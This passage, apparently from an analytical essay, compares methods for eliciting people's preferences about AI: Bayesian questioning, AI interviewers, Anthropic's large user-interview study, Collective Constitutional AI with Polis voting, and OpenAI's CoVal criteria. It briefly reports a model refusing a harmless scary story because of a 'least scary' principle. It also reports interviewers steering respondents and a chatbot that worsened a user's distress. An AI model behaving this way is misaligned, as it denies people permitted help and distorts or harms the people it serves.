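In GATE, the model chose questions by following a general instruction to be informative. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduced OPEN, a system that keeps a running estimate of what the person likes and calculates which question is expected to reduce the uncertainty in that estimate the most. It then asks that question.

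Suppose the system thinks a reader is equally likely to prefer science or politics. Its uncertainty is then one bit, the same as for a coin flip. If readers choose the article that matches their preference 90 percent of the time, asking the reader to choose between a science article and a politics article reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits on average, a gain of 0.53 bits. A question about sport would gain nothing if both types of reader would answer it the same way.

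For news articles, OPEN worked as follows:

1. GPT-4 listed ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by importance.
2. The program built options with two features each, giving 45 options and 990 possible pairs, and calculated which pair would be most informative.
3. GPT-4 turned that pair into an ordinary question and wrote an example article for each option.
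4. The person chose one, and the program updated its estimate of how much each feature mattered to them.
5. After five minutes of questions, the program predicted which of two real articles the person would prefer, for 15 pairs, using the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models also use.

About 40 people took part in each version of the experiment. When GPT-4 made the predictions from the transcript, open questions did far better than pairwise ones, including the pairwise questions that OPEN had chosen. But the best result came from combining OPEN's pairwise questions with OPEN's own predictor.

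That predictor could not use open answers, such as a sentence about someone's favourite internet forums, because it learns from choices between two options with known features. The experiment therefore doesn't show that pairwise questions reveal more. A predictor that could process both kinds of answer learned less from the pairwise ones. Pairwise questions produced better results because their answers worked with a better predictor. A developer faces a similar trade-off when an open answer contains more than the training method can use.

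OPEN also has the weakness of fixed lists, because GPT-4 chose the ten features before the person said anything, and the person's answers could not add more. Among participants asked open questions, one complained that the chatbot ignored much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'", and another that it kept repeating the same question. Handa and colleagues confirmed both complaints from the transcripts.

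### Longer answers, but are they new?

Neither experiment isolates the benefit of follow-up questions that respond to what the person said. A better comparison would ask everyone the same opening question but give only some of them the adaptive interviewer.

In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot interviewer with about 1,800 Americans in July 2024. The chatbot was built on the older GPT-3 and could ask at most one follow-up per question. People asked for more detail gave more specific answers and more reasons than people who weren't, on questions about the country's most important problem and the state of the economy.

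The follow-ups produced little sign of new ideas. The extra text did not use a more varied vocabulary, and its wording differed from other respondents' no more than the wording of ordinary answers did. This evidence is indirect, since someone can express a rare view in common words. Having a coder count new themes before and after each follow-up would give a clearer answer.

Asking for more detail lengthened the average chat from three minutes to six. The request on the first question also raised drop-out by 2 to 3 percentage points. Later requests did not, perhaps because the people who disliked them had already left. Ratings of the survey, which exclude people who quit, were only slightly worse.

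A fixed follow-up question is a stricter comparison for an AI interviewer, because it also prompts people to say more. Austin, Hohe and colleagues randomly assigned 2,243 Americans in December 2024 to five versions of a survey about immigration and tariffs (*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, 2025). One version had only closed questions, and another added "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" The other three included an AI interviewer that could ask up to three follow-ups on each topic. The interviews produced more reasons, and more specific ones. The median completion time rose from about 6 minutes with only closed questions to about 14 when the interview came first, but people were no less satisfied.

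Geiecke and Jaravel compared their language-model interviewer with ordinary text boxes in a study of what gives people's lives meaning. People who talked to the interviewer wrote 142 percent more words. In the 466 interviews, caring for pets, which few designers would have put on a list of answers, came up as often as religion and spirituality. But people might have mentioned their pets in a text box too, so this is better evidence for open questions than for follow-up questions.

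Not every comparison favours adaptive questions. In a 2025 experiment cited by Geiecke and Jaravel, Cuevas and colleagues compared an AI interviewer with a script that asked everyone the same follow-ups. People were more satisfied with the AI interviewer, but their answers were no richer on several measures. A developer with a small budget could reasonably start by adding a fixed "why?" follow-up and checking what it misses.

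### Comparisons with human interviewers

To compare language models with human interviewers, Geiecke and Jaravel recruited four doctoral students or recent graduates to conduct interviews. Eight sociology students then graded transcripts without being told which kind of interview each came from. A grade of 3 meant the interview was as good as an average expert could have conducted with the same respondent in half an hour, and a 5 meant it was as good as the best expert could have conducted.

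| Interview | Average grade, compared with an expert using text chat | Average grade, compared with an expert in person |
|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human interviewer, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI interviewer, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI interviewer, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades, so the AI's lead over the human interviewers in text chat could easily be chance. Speaking may matter as much as who asks the questions, since both human and AI interviewers did better when people could talk.

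Graders could judge only the transcripts, so their grades cannot be used to test a common objection to AI interviewers. Qualitative researchers writing in Social Science Space (2026) doubt that a model without lived experience can connect with people well enough to understand their worlds. They worry that careless use of AI will undermine research that depends on human connection. If people confide less in a machine, graders cannot tell from the transcript what they withheld. But some people may confide more. Among the French voters whom Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed before the 2024 election, those who preferred an AI interviewer often said that it did not judge them.

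### How the interviewer can change the answer

An interviewer can influence people by suggesting an answer, by misstating what they said, or just by making them explain themselves.

Models can be told not to ask leading questions, but they do not always follow instructions. Geiecke and Jaravel found that current models had difficulty following even a rule to ask only one question per message.

Barari and colleagues' experiment shows why a respondent's approval of a summary is weak evidence that the summary is right. In one version, the chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked the respondent to confirm it. Respondents confirmed 92 to 96 percent of these categories, depending on the question, but human coders who read the same answers agreed with only 61 to 91 percent. When respondents could choose "none of the above", fewer than 5 percent did, although the coders used it for 10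 to 40 percent of answers.

Barari and colleagues see this as acquiescence, the tendency to say yes. Part of the gap may be better explained by respondents knowing what they meant, while coders have only their words. But the rarity of "none of the above" should concern anyone looking for unusual views, because a person whose view fits no category may accept the nearest one when a chatbot offers it.

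Austin and colleagues found that explaining an opinion can change it. People answered a closed question about each policy on a seven-point scale, and answered it again later in the survey. The researchers measured polarisation as an answer's distance from the midpoint, so moving from "somewhat agree" to "agree" counted as one step. People who had explained their first answer to the AI interviewer gave more polarised answers the second time. They may have been looking for reasons to defend what they had already said.

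The researchers doubt that anyone can say whether a person's quick answer or their answer after an interview shows their true attitude. If the person constructs a preference while answering, there may be no earlier attitude to recover. A developer still has to choose which answers to use. An assistant trained on quick answers would serve people's first reactions, while one trained on answers given after an interview would serve their considered and perhaps hardened views.

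Li and colleagues looked for a similar effect in GATE and did not find one. People who had talked to GPT-4 gave much the same judgments on the test cases as people who had written a paragraph. This is compatible with the other result, because writing a paragraph also makes people think, and groups of 20 to 30 are too small to reveal a modest shift. Participants also judged new cases, so they had no earlier answer to defend.

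### What 80,508 Claude users said

Anthropic (2025) used this method on a much larger scale, in a pilot of Anthropic Interviewer with 1,250 professionals. The tool is a version of Anthropic's model Claude that drafts an interview plan for researchers to edit, conducts interviews of 10 to 15 minutes, and helps to analyse them. In the pilot, 97.6 percent of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7. Anthropic warned that people who know an AI is asking about their use of AI may answer differently from how they would answer a person.

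Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to take part in a second study. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on the interviews, which covered 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. Using many languages removed a barrier in PRISM, where everyone had to write in English.

The interview asked everyone what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. It then asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and whether AI could develop in ways that would be contrary to the vision or to the person's values. In between, the model asked follow-ups of its own. Claude then assigned each person's main wish to one of nine categories:

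| Main wish | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% |
| Life management | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

Many people began by asking for help with work. When the interviewer asked what this would make possible for them, some described what they wanted outside work, such as more time with family once their emails were automated. A Colombian office worker said that AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

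If the interview had stopped after the first answer, Claude would presumably have classified some of these people under professional excellence instead of time freedom. A developer would also draw different lessons from the two answers. Someone who wants to excel at work may welcome an assistant that suggests another improvement to a report, while someone who wants to get home may prefer one that says the report is good enough.

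The follow-up question may have uncovered the reason behind the first answer. It may also have encouraged a more admirable answer, because few people will say they just like efficiency when asked what it would enable. Anthropic did not randomly omit the follow-up for some people, so the study cannot separate these explanations. The 11.1 percent of people categorized under time freedom also includes those who asked for time from the start, so it does not measure how many changed their answer.

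One participant's full transcript, published in the blog post *anthropic research subject #80,508*, shows both the strengths and the risks of the method. The participant wanted help with research, organising and planning. The interviewer asked what that would free them up to do, which presupposes that the point of such help is to free people for something else. The participant replied that they wanted to be like an orchestra conductor. The interviewer praised the image and kept returning to it.

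Later, the participant said that one coding tool always made them feel in control. The interviewer treated control as central to their vision and asked why AI that overrode instructions would conflict with it. The participant answered, "If I'm not driving the conversation, why am I in it?" They may have felt this strongly all along, since they reread the transcript three months later and found that their thinking had changed little. But the interviewer's paraphrases had helped make control the main theme, and the transcript would present a classifier with an unusually consistent person.

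The most surprising answer came after the planned questions, when the participant was asked whether anything had been left out. They described a period of stress in which a chatbot had encouraged them to dwell on their insecurities, leaving them in a bad mental state for days. None of the earlier follow-up questions had brought this up. Ending with an open question takes almost no time and lets people raise things the interviewer did not think to ask about.

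### A closed survey from the same months

On Anthropic's behalf, YouGov asked 51,993 people aged 16 or older in the United States closed questions about AI between 1 November and 11 December 2025. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic (2026) published the results as the first wave of a survey called Anthropic Public Record.

When people chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48 percent included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. Helping people with disabilities came second, at 36 percent. In the interviews, societal transformation was the main wish of only 9.4 percent, and that category covers curing disease as well as tackling poverty, climate change and inequality.

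The survey also listed 20 possible harms. People flagged those that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". The interviews used no list, and Claude recorded every concern people raised when asked about unwelcome developments.

| Concern | Survey: at least somewhat worried | Interviews: raised the concern |
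|---|---|---|
| Job loss (in the interviews, jobs and the economy) | 64% | 22.3% |
| Dependence on AI for thinking (in the interviews, loss of thinking skills) | 56% | 16.3% |
| Misinformation | 52% | 13.6% |
| Unreliability | Not among the top three | 26.7% |

The survey's top three concerns appear in the same relative order in both studies, but at very different levels. Unreliability, the top concern in the interviews, was not among the survey's top three, either because the survey didn't list it or because fewer than 52 percent of respondents were worried about it.

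The differences resemble those seen when survey researchers replace an open question with a list of answers. But the two studies also differed in whom they asked, what they asked and how they counted the answers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of format.

Differences in country and experience with AI probably explain only a small part of the gap. The interviews covered the whole world, but the figure for jobs and the economy was 24.6 percent in North America, only slightly above the overall 22.3 percent. All the interviewees used AI, while many survey respondents did not, and people who use AI tend to worry less. But even among survey respondents who used AI at work every day, 54 percent were worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of those who did not use it at all. Claude users who volunteer for an interview may still differ from other daily users in ways these figures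 do not measure.

Counting rules matter more for the hopes. If everyone picks three of 17 items, the average item is chosen by 17.6 percent of people, whereas if each person counts toward only one of nine categories, the average category gets about 11 percent. Curing disease, at 48 percent, was chosen 2.7 times as often as the average item, while societal transformation, at 9.4 percent, was slightly below the average category. The different rules therefore account for part of the gap between the two percentages, but not for the difference in relative popularity.

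The categories also divide health differently. Claude put wishes for better personal health under personal transformation. Physical health accounted for about 8 percent of that category, or 1.1 percent of all interviewees. Adding these people to everyone under societal transformation gives 10.5 percent, still far below 48 percent.

The wording of the questions is a more likely explanation. The survey asked about hopes for AI in general, but the magic-wand question asked what AI would do "for you" or, in the published transcript, what it could help with "in your life". A healthy person could sincerely hope for a cure for Alzheimer's in the survey and less paperwork in the interview. Some answers were both personal and general, such as a Polish software engineer's hope that AI would help find a cure for their daughter's neural disorder.

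The wording of the question about concerns probably led more people to mention unreliability in the same way. After describing a personal vision, people were asked what would be contrary to it. If someone has just wished for an assistant to run their schedule, the obvious answer is an assistant that makes mistakes.

Even within the interviews, the figures depend on how Anthropic counted. Unreliability came up in 26.7 percent of answers to the question about concerns, but by Claude's count, 37 percent of people discussed it as a harm to good decisions somewhere in the interview. That difference of about 10 points is more than twice the gap between unreliability and jobs in the original ranking.

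A fair test of format would take people from one panel and randomly give half of them a list and the other half an interview. It would ask both groups about the same subject, either their hopes for the world or their hopes for themselves, and would have to count at most three hopes per person in each group.

### Who asked, who answered and who sorted the answers

Anthropic sells the product that the interviewees use, designed the interview, and used its own model to ask the questions and sort the answers. The interview asked about hopes before concerns, which Anthropic acknowledges may have led people to dwell on the positive. A company in this position might also prefer the finding that 81 percent of people had seen AI take a step towards their vision.

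Some of the published results are unflattering, though. Some people felt emotionally dependent on Claude, and 10.8 percent worried about AI being too agreeable. In the closed survey, only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. A commercial interest can also influence results less visibly, through the choice of questions and categories. Outsiders can check for this in the pilot because the company released all 1,250 transcripts.

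Anthropic defends the interviews in detail against one possible objection. People who mentioned a benefit, such as emotional support, were more likely than others to mention the matching harm, such as dependence, and asking what would be "contrary to your vision" could have prompted them to do so. Anthropic replies that the question format should then have affected every topic about equally, yet such pairs occurred between 1.6 and 3 times as often as expected, depending on the topic. This shows that the format is not the whole explanation, but a format need not affect every topic equally. For example, it is easier to imagine becoming too attached to a comforting chatbot than to see how starting a business with AI could lead to losing your job.

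Interviewees were also volunteers who found Claude useful enough to keep using it. The sample therefore left out people who had given up on AI or never tried it, and a larger sample recruited the same way would not correct this.

The large sample is more likely to include rare views among the kind of people who volunteered. If one in 10,000 such people would mention a view, about eight of the 80,508 would do so. But as with written answers, a view can go unnoticed if no category exists for it.

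Recording only one main wish per person hides their other wishes, including common ones. Someone who wants both more time with family and a cure for a disease appears in only one category. Claude could record several concerns per person, and people averaged 2.3. If they had a similar number of wishes, the table of hopes leaves out more than half of them. The missing wishes would mostly be second choices, and including them could greatly raise the total for a goal such as curing disease, which many people may value without putting it first.

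### Whether the interviews feed training

In GATE and OPEN, a model or program immediately uses a person's answers to predict what that person will choose. It is much less clear how answers to interviews like Anthropic's affect model behaviour.

Anthropic's terms allow it to use interview responses in a broad range of ways. For the December 2025 sessions, Anthropic says it will use responses to conduct research, "improve our models and services" and publish results. For sessions after 23 March 2026, the terms use the more general phrase "research and improvements". In the published transcript, the interviewer told the participant that the company would use the study's findings in building Claude.

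These statements permit training but do not show that it happened. *What 81,000 people want from AI* says that the interviews inform how Anthropic builds Claude, and mentions further research on users' wellbeing and the economy. It does not describe training a reward model on the answers or turning them into written principles. A participant's wish for more time with family may have influenced what Anthropic studies next, but there is no public evidence that it changed how Claude responds.

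## Lists that respondents can add to

Two projects, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, gave people a list to respond to and let them add to it. In both, a reader can trace a participant's sentence to a written principle or criterion, whereas an answer from Anthropic's interviews is hard to trace to anything Claude does. Seeded items are those the designers put on the list beforehand, and write-in items are those respondents add.

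An "Other" box like PRISM's collects write-ins, but other respondents don't see them, so a developer can't tell how many people would have agreed with each one. In 2015 the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Karen Levy proposed the wiki survey, which shows each accepted write-in to later respondents. On their website, All Our Ideas, people choose between two items at a time and can add an item whenever they like.

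In 2010 the New York City mayor's office started such a survey with 25 ideas for a greener city. The 1,436 respondents submitted 464 more, and the office added 244 of them to the list. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas were write-ins, including one to plug ships into the electricity grid so that they would not idle in port. In a similar survey about education by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, seven of the top ten ideas were write-ins.

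Write-ins scored lower than seeded ideas on average, but they took most of the top places, largely because there were so many of them. In New York, 8 percent of the seeded ideas reached the top ten, compared with 3 percent of the write-ins. Some successful write-ins offered better wording rather than a new idea. OECD staff said they would never have phrased a priority as "Teach to think, not to regurgitate".

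### Principles chosen by public vote

In 2023 Anthropic and a research organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project used a similar design to write principles for a language model. They considered All Our Ideas and even built a prototype with it, but chose Polis, a platform on which people vote on one statement at a time. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the process:

1. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, aiming to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam.
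2. They seeded Polis with 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.
3. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on each statement they saw. After 30 votes, or after voting on everything available, they could add statements for others to vote on.
4. Moderators removed or rewrote unsuitable statements.
5. The researchers kept the statements with the most agreement across groups of voters, merged similar ones and turned them into instructions for training.

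Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The published average of 34 seems to be votes per statement. Only 275 statements remained after moderation, so a typical participant voted on at most about one in seven of them.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria set in advance. It removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. It also removed requests that a change of principles could not satisfy, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events. Anthropic's blog post about *Collective Constitutional AI* says reasonable people could disagree with some of these decisions, such as the removal of a statement that people with a criminal record should not have access to AI.

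### How Polis measures consensus

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how the platform finds groups of like-minded voters. It records an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then places people on a two-dimensional map, where those who vote alike are close together. Finally, it divides them into two to five groups, using the number that separates them best. Anthropic's participants formed two groups.

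For each statement, Polis estimates the probability that a member of each group would agree, then multiplies the probabilities. With two groups, the formula is

consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

If 90 percent of each group agrees with a statement, its consensus score is 0.81. If 99 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other agree, the score is 0.59. The researchers' cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach with 85 percent support in each group. A statement with unanimous support in one group still failed if 28 percent of the other disagreed or passed.

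The formula does not account for group size. If 100 of 1,000 people form a group, 28 of them could block a statement that everyone else supported. Small and colleagues designed the measure to protect minorities in this way, but it does not help a minority get its own principle adopted. If all of group B and 30 percent of group A want a principle, it scores 0.30 and fails. A minority can also veto a statement only if the map identifies it as a group. People who share one unusual opinion but otherwise vote like their neighbours are spread across the groups and cast only a few dissenting votes in each.

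The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then went down the ranked list of public statements until they had the same number. The support cutoff of 0.723 came from that count, not from a judgment about how much support a principle ought to have. The median statement scored 0.70, so a slightly lower cutoff could have admitted many more statements.

The researchers concluded that participants largely agreed about how chatbots should behave. The voting data fit this conclusion, but a list of statements that are hard to oppose, such as "AI should be respectful", would also produce high agreement. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, would also raise every score. The researchers acknowledge that people can agree on a general principle and still disagree about how to apply it.

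### Which statements passed

The paper gives two examples of statements that failed because the groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put individual liberty and personal responsibility above collective welfare. The paper calls them public statements, but both are on its list of seed statements, so the researchers had raised the question that divided the participants.

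Other statements failed because they had too little support overall. In these, participants proposed that AI should have emotion, should not give advice, should not be trained on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, and should be an ordained minister.

Nine of the 21 seed statements reappear in the public constitution, either almost word for word or merged with similar statements from participants. The researchers had tagged eight seeds as potentially controversial, including ones about free speech, marginalised communities and democracy. None of those eight reappears in recognisable form, although one principle mentions conspiracy theories, the subject of one of the eight.

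The best example of a useful write-in concerns disability. No seed statement mentioned it, and Anthropic's constitution had no specific principle about accessibility, but the idea won broad agreement in both groups once participants wrote it down. Three of their statements became a principle favouring responses that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. Voting on write-ins works well for popular ideas that the designers missed. An unpopular write-in, such as the ordained minister statement, remains in the published votes but never reaches the model.

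### From statements to a trained model

Three researchers independently merged overlapping statements, then discussed and settled their differences. Merging hides how many people thought of the same thing. Anthropic's blog post says that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion, and that the team was not sure it had made the right choice.

The researchers then reworded each statement as an instruction for Constitutional AI, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final constitution had 75 principles. About half of its concepts overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. More of its principles also described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

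Even light rewording can change a statement's effect. One principle reads "Choose the response that is least scary". Whoever proposed the idea may have been thinking of an AI that frightens its users, not of fiction. The model trained on the public constitution refused to tell a scary story about death, while one trained on Anthropic's constitution told one.

The researchers trained these two models the same way except for the constitution. People who compared them found them about equally helpful. The model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher for harmlessness, which means people would prefer it about 53 percent of the time. This difference was barely statistically significant, and Anthropic's blog post had reported no significant difference.

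Social bias fell especially sharply for disability and physical appearance. The researchers suggest that the accessibility principle helped with disability. This is plausible, but no principle mentions physical appearance, so something else must have reduced that bias and could have reduced bias about disability too. Training a third model without the accessibility principle would have tested this explanation.

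A principle can also win the vote but have little effect on training. The researchers used the same prompts for both models, which Anthropic now considers a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts.

On a test of political opinions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to give opinions more often, in line with the public's demand for impartiality. If so, the lower similarity is consistent with the public's wishes, since people can hold strong opinions and still not want an assistant to share them. On factual questions, the public model was often more direct. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, for example, it answered no and explained the evidence, while the other model answered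 that it had no view.

### OpenAI's private write-ins

OpenAI's collective alignment study of August 2025 asked about more specific behaviour. Participants in 19 countries each judged replies to five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. After ranking the replies to a prompt, they rated six prewritten criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that a reply should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should not, and a rating further from zero meant that the participant cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, but no other participant saw them.

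To find where people disagreed with its Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Spec. Participants agreed with this model about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI was looking for preferences that many participants shared, so a criterion that only one person wrote was unlikely to change the Spec.

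In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues released the criteria as CoVal, after using language models to remove irrelevant, unclear or contradictory ones. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The average prompt had 15.4 criteria and 16.7 participants. If the cleaning usually kept all six seed criteria, participants wrote about nine of the criteria for each prompt.

One criterion, "be neutral and take a position on one side", was removed as contradictory. Its author may have been careless, but someone who wants neutrality in some cases and a clear position in others could easily have written it too. An interview with the model could have given the author a chance to clarify.

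To score a reply, Hitzig and colleagues first give each criterion a weight:

weight = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

Multiplying the mean rating by the fourth root of the number of raters gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but each additional rater adds less. A write-in that only its author rated, at 9, has a weight of 9, because the fourth root of 1 is 1. A seeded criterion with a mean rating of 5 from 16 people has a weight of 10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Using the mean ratings alone would have given the write-in almost twice the weight of the seeded criterion, while adding up the ratings would have given the seeded criterion a weight of 80 and the write-in 9.

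A program then adds the weights of the criteria that a reply satisfies and divides the sum by the highest achievable total. Suppose the prompt also has a seeded criterion describing an unwanted behaviour, which 16 people rated −4 on average, giving it a weight of −8. A reply that satisfies the write-in and the first seeded criterion and avoids the unwanted behaviour scores 19 out of 19. If a reply satisfies the first seeded criterion but shows the unwanted behaviour and ignores the write-in, it scores 2 out of 19, or about 0.11.

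One person's idea can therefore matter nearly as much as a criterion that 16 people rated. If several people write similar criteria, each one adds to the total. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, four of the 13 criteria are requests for data or real examples. Without votes on write-ins, this repetition roughly indicates how popular an idea is. But it also rewards long replies that work through everyone's requests, as Hitzig and colleagues warn.

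### Keeping conflicts or removing them

CoVal-full, one of CoVal's two versions, keeps all the usable criteria, including those that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, no reply can fully satisfy both the criterion to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it and the criterion to include relevant Islamic context.

CoVal-core keeps up to four criteria per prompt. Language models, with some human review, rewrote every criterion as something a reply should do, merged similar ones, and chose the highest-rated ones that did not conflict. About 95 percent of prompts have four. The criteria count equally, so a reply scores 0.75 if it satisfies three of four.

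Choosing by average rating could favour write-ins, since a write-in rated 9 only by the person who wrote it ranks above an item with a mean of 5 from 16 people. Whether it does depends on how the merging step adjusts the ratings, which Hitzig and colleagues do not explain in detail. They do say that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

For example, CoVal-full keeps the criterion about staying neutral on basic income unless the evidence is overwhelming. CoVal-core drops the exception and includes a criterion for giving thorough pros and cons so that users can reach their own conclusion.

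Removing conflicts between criteria does not always work either. One parent asked for help in talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core criteria require the model to keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would see that affirmation as taking a position. But anyone who reads the criteria can notice the conflict, remove one of the conflicting criteria and recalculate the scores, which is not possible with a reward model trained only on choices.

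### A test against the average rater

Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the scores predict what people prefer. For 140 prompts, a language model rewrote the crowd's favourite reply twice, once to satisfy some of the criteria and once simply to be clearer and more helpful. Then 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, ranked the two rewrites and the original reply.

When someone preferred one reply to another, the preferred reply had the higher score a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ordering more often, in 75 percent of pairs for CoVal-full and 76 percent for CoVal-core. Individual choices are harder to predict because people disagree. For example, if a typical majority contains 74 percent of people, a score that picks the majority's favourite in 75 percent of pairs will match 62 percent of individual choices.

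On the four replies in the original study, agreement with the crowd was only 0.61 for CoVal-full and 0.58 for CoVal-core, even though the same participants had written the criteria after reading those replies. Hitzig and colleagues caution that these figures are hard to compare with those for the new replies. A likely reason for the gap is that most of the original replies expressed different opinions, whereas the new ones were all versions of the crowd's favourite. If so, the higher figures come from replies that gave people less reason to disagree about values.

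A test of this kind cannot show whether minority criteria were worth keeping, because its result does not improve when a criterion helps only a minority of raters. Suppose that 90 of 100 raters prefer a secular reply to a message about grief and 10 prefer a religious one. If a criterion favoring religious comfort has too little weight to change which reply scores higher, the test result is the same with or without it. If it has enough weight to put the religious reply first, the scores predict 10 percent of these choices instead of 90 percent.

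For the same reason, the nearly equal results for the two versions do not rule out that CoVal-core omitted something important. The two versions ordered the replies the same way in about 90 percent of pairs, so only about 42 of the 420 pairs (three for each of 140 prompts) could reveal a difference between them. A difference of 0.01 in the results amounts to about four pairs.

It would be fairer to test each write-in criterion on the person who wrote it. The 685 returning participants saw only prompts they had judged before, so the researchers could check whether each person preferred replies that satisfied their own criterion. A criterion that predicts its author's choices is worth keeping for that person, even if it worsens predictions for everyone else.

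### What the seeds suggest to people

Both projects showed people the designers' items before asking for new ones. Hitzig and colleagues concede that seeded criteria may anchor people's answers to the examples or fail to bring out concerns specific to the prompt. Their participants had also just read four replies, which could have suggested other things to write about.

Leaving out the seeds causes problems too. In Anthropic's pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. Seeds can also help someone who has an opinion but struggles to express it as a rule.

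*Collective Constitutional AI* says that its choice of seed statements probably made little difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But those voters also wrote some of the first statements that later participants saw, so the seeds could have influenced the results indirectly. Small and colleagues add that statements submitted early tend to collect more votes. Neither project compared different sets of seeds in random halves of its sample. A simpler experiment would ask half the participants for their own ideas before showing them any statements.

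CoVal's scoring also favors seeds. With 16 raters, a seed gets twice the weight of a write-in with the same mean rating, only because the designers supplied it.

### Showing write-ins to other people

CoVal's scoring rule makes it possible to calculate what would happen if other people could rate write-ins. Suppose someone adds a write-in and gives it a rating of 9, and then 15 other people rate it.

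| Ratings from the other 15 people | Mean of all 16 | Weight if others rate it | Weight if only the author rates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Three 9s and twelve 0s | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| All 0 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 9 |
| All −3 | −2.25 | −4.5 | 9 |

Showing a write-in to other respondents doubles its weight if everyone shares the view, as happens when designers overlook something obvious. The weight falls nearly to zero if nobody else cares, and becomes negative if the others mildly dislike the idea. Keeping write-ins private stops a rare view from losing weight this way, but it does the same for a passing whim. A developer who sees only the 9 cannot tell which row of the table applies.

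Other people may also recognise a concern they would not have thought of themselves. This matters in CoVal because few people see each prompt. By the formula for rare views, if 1 percent of people would write a particular criterion, there is only about a 16 percent chance that anyone will write it for a prompt with 17 participants.

Statements submitted by the public can also prompt reworded versions that more people accept. In a 2015 Taiwanese consultation about Uber, the company's opponents tended to disagree that taxi drivers had bad manners, but accepted that taxi services could improve. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed such distinctions.

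Polis creates another risk for unpopular statements, because it shows people some statements more often than others. Small and colleagues give this formula for a statement's priority:

priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

E measures how much a statement helps to place voters on the map, and N is the number of votes it has received. The last factor in the brackets makes new statements more likely to appear. It starts at 9, falls to 2 after 15 votes and then approaches 1. After that, voters are unlikely to see a statement with little support. If two statements have 30 votes each and are otherwise alike, one with 24 agreements is about 39 times as likely to appear next as one with three. Favoring popular statements makes good use of voters' time when the aim is consensus, but it leaves less data on unpopular views.

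Rare views can be excluded even without a vote. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) presents Grounded Constitutional AI, a method for building a constitution from people's reasons and general statements of values. To choose among the general statements, a program represents each one as a point, placing statements with similar meanings close together, and gives priority to those near the centre. The researchers treat centrality as a rough substitute for consensus. A statement unlike the others will usually lie near the edge, so this method tends to leave it out before anyone has said whether they agree with it.

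A developer can show a write-in to other people without letting them outvote the person who wrote it. In the second row of the table, four of the 16 people care strongly about the criterion and the rest are indifferent. A developer can't see this split from the mean of 2.25, but can see it by keeping the individual ratings. Since the others would not mind, the developer could adopt the criterion for everyone or offer it as an option. Hitzig and colleagues similarly suggest reporting results under different weightings or for subgroups when opinion is split. CoVal's data allow this for the seeded criteria but not for the write-ins, because each write-in has only one rating.
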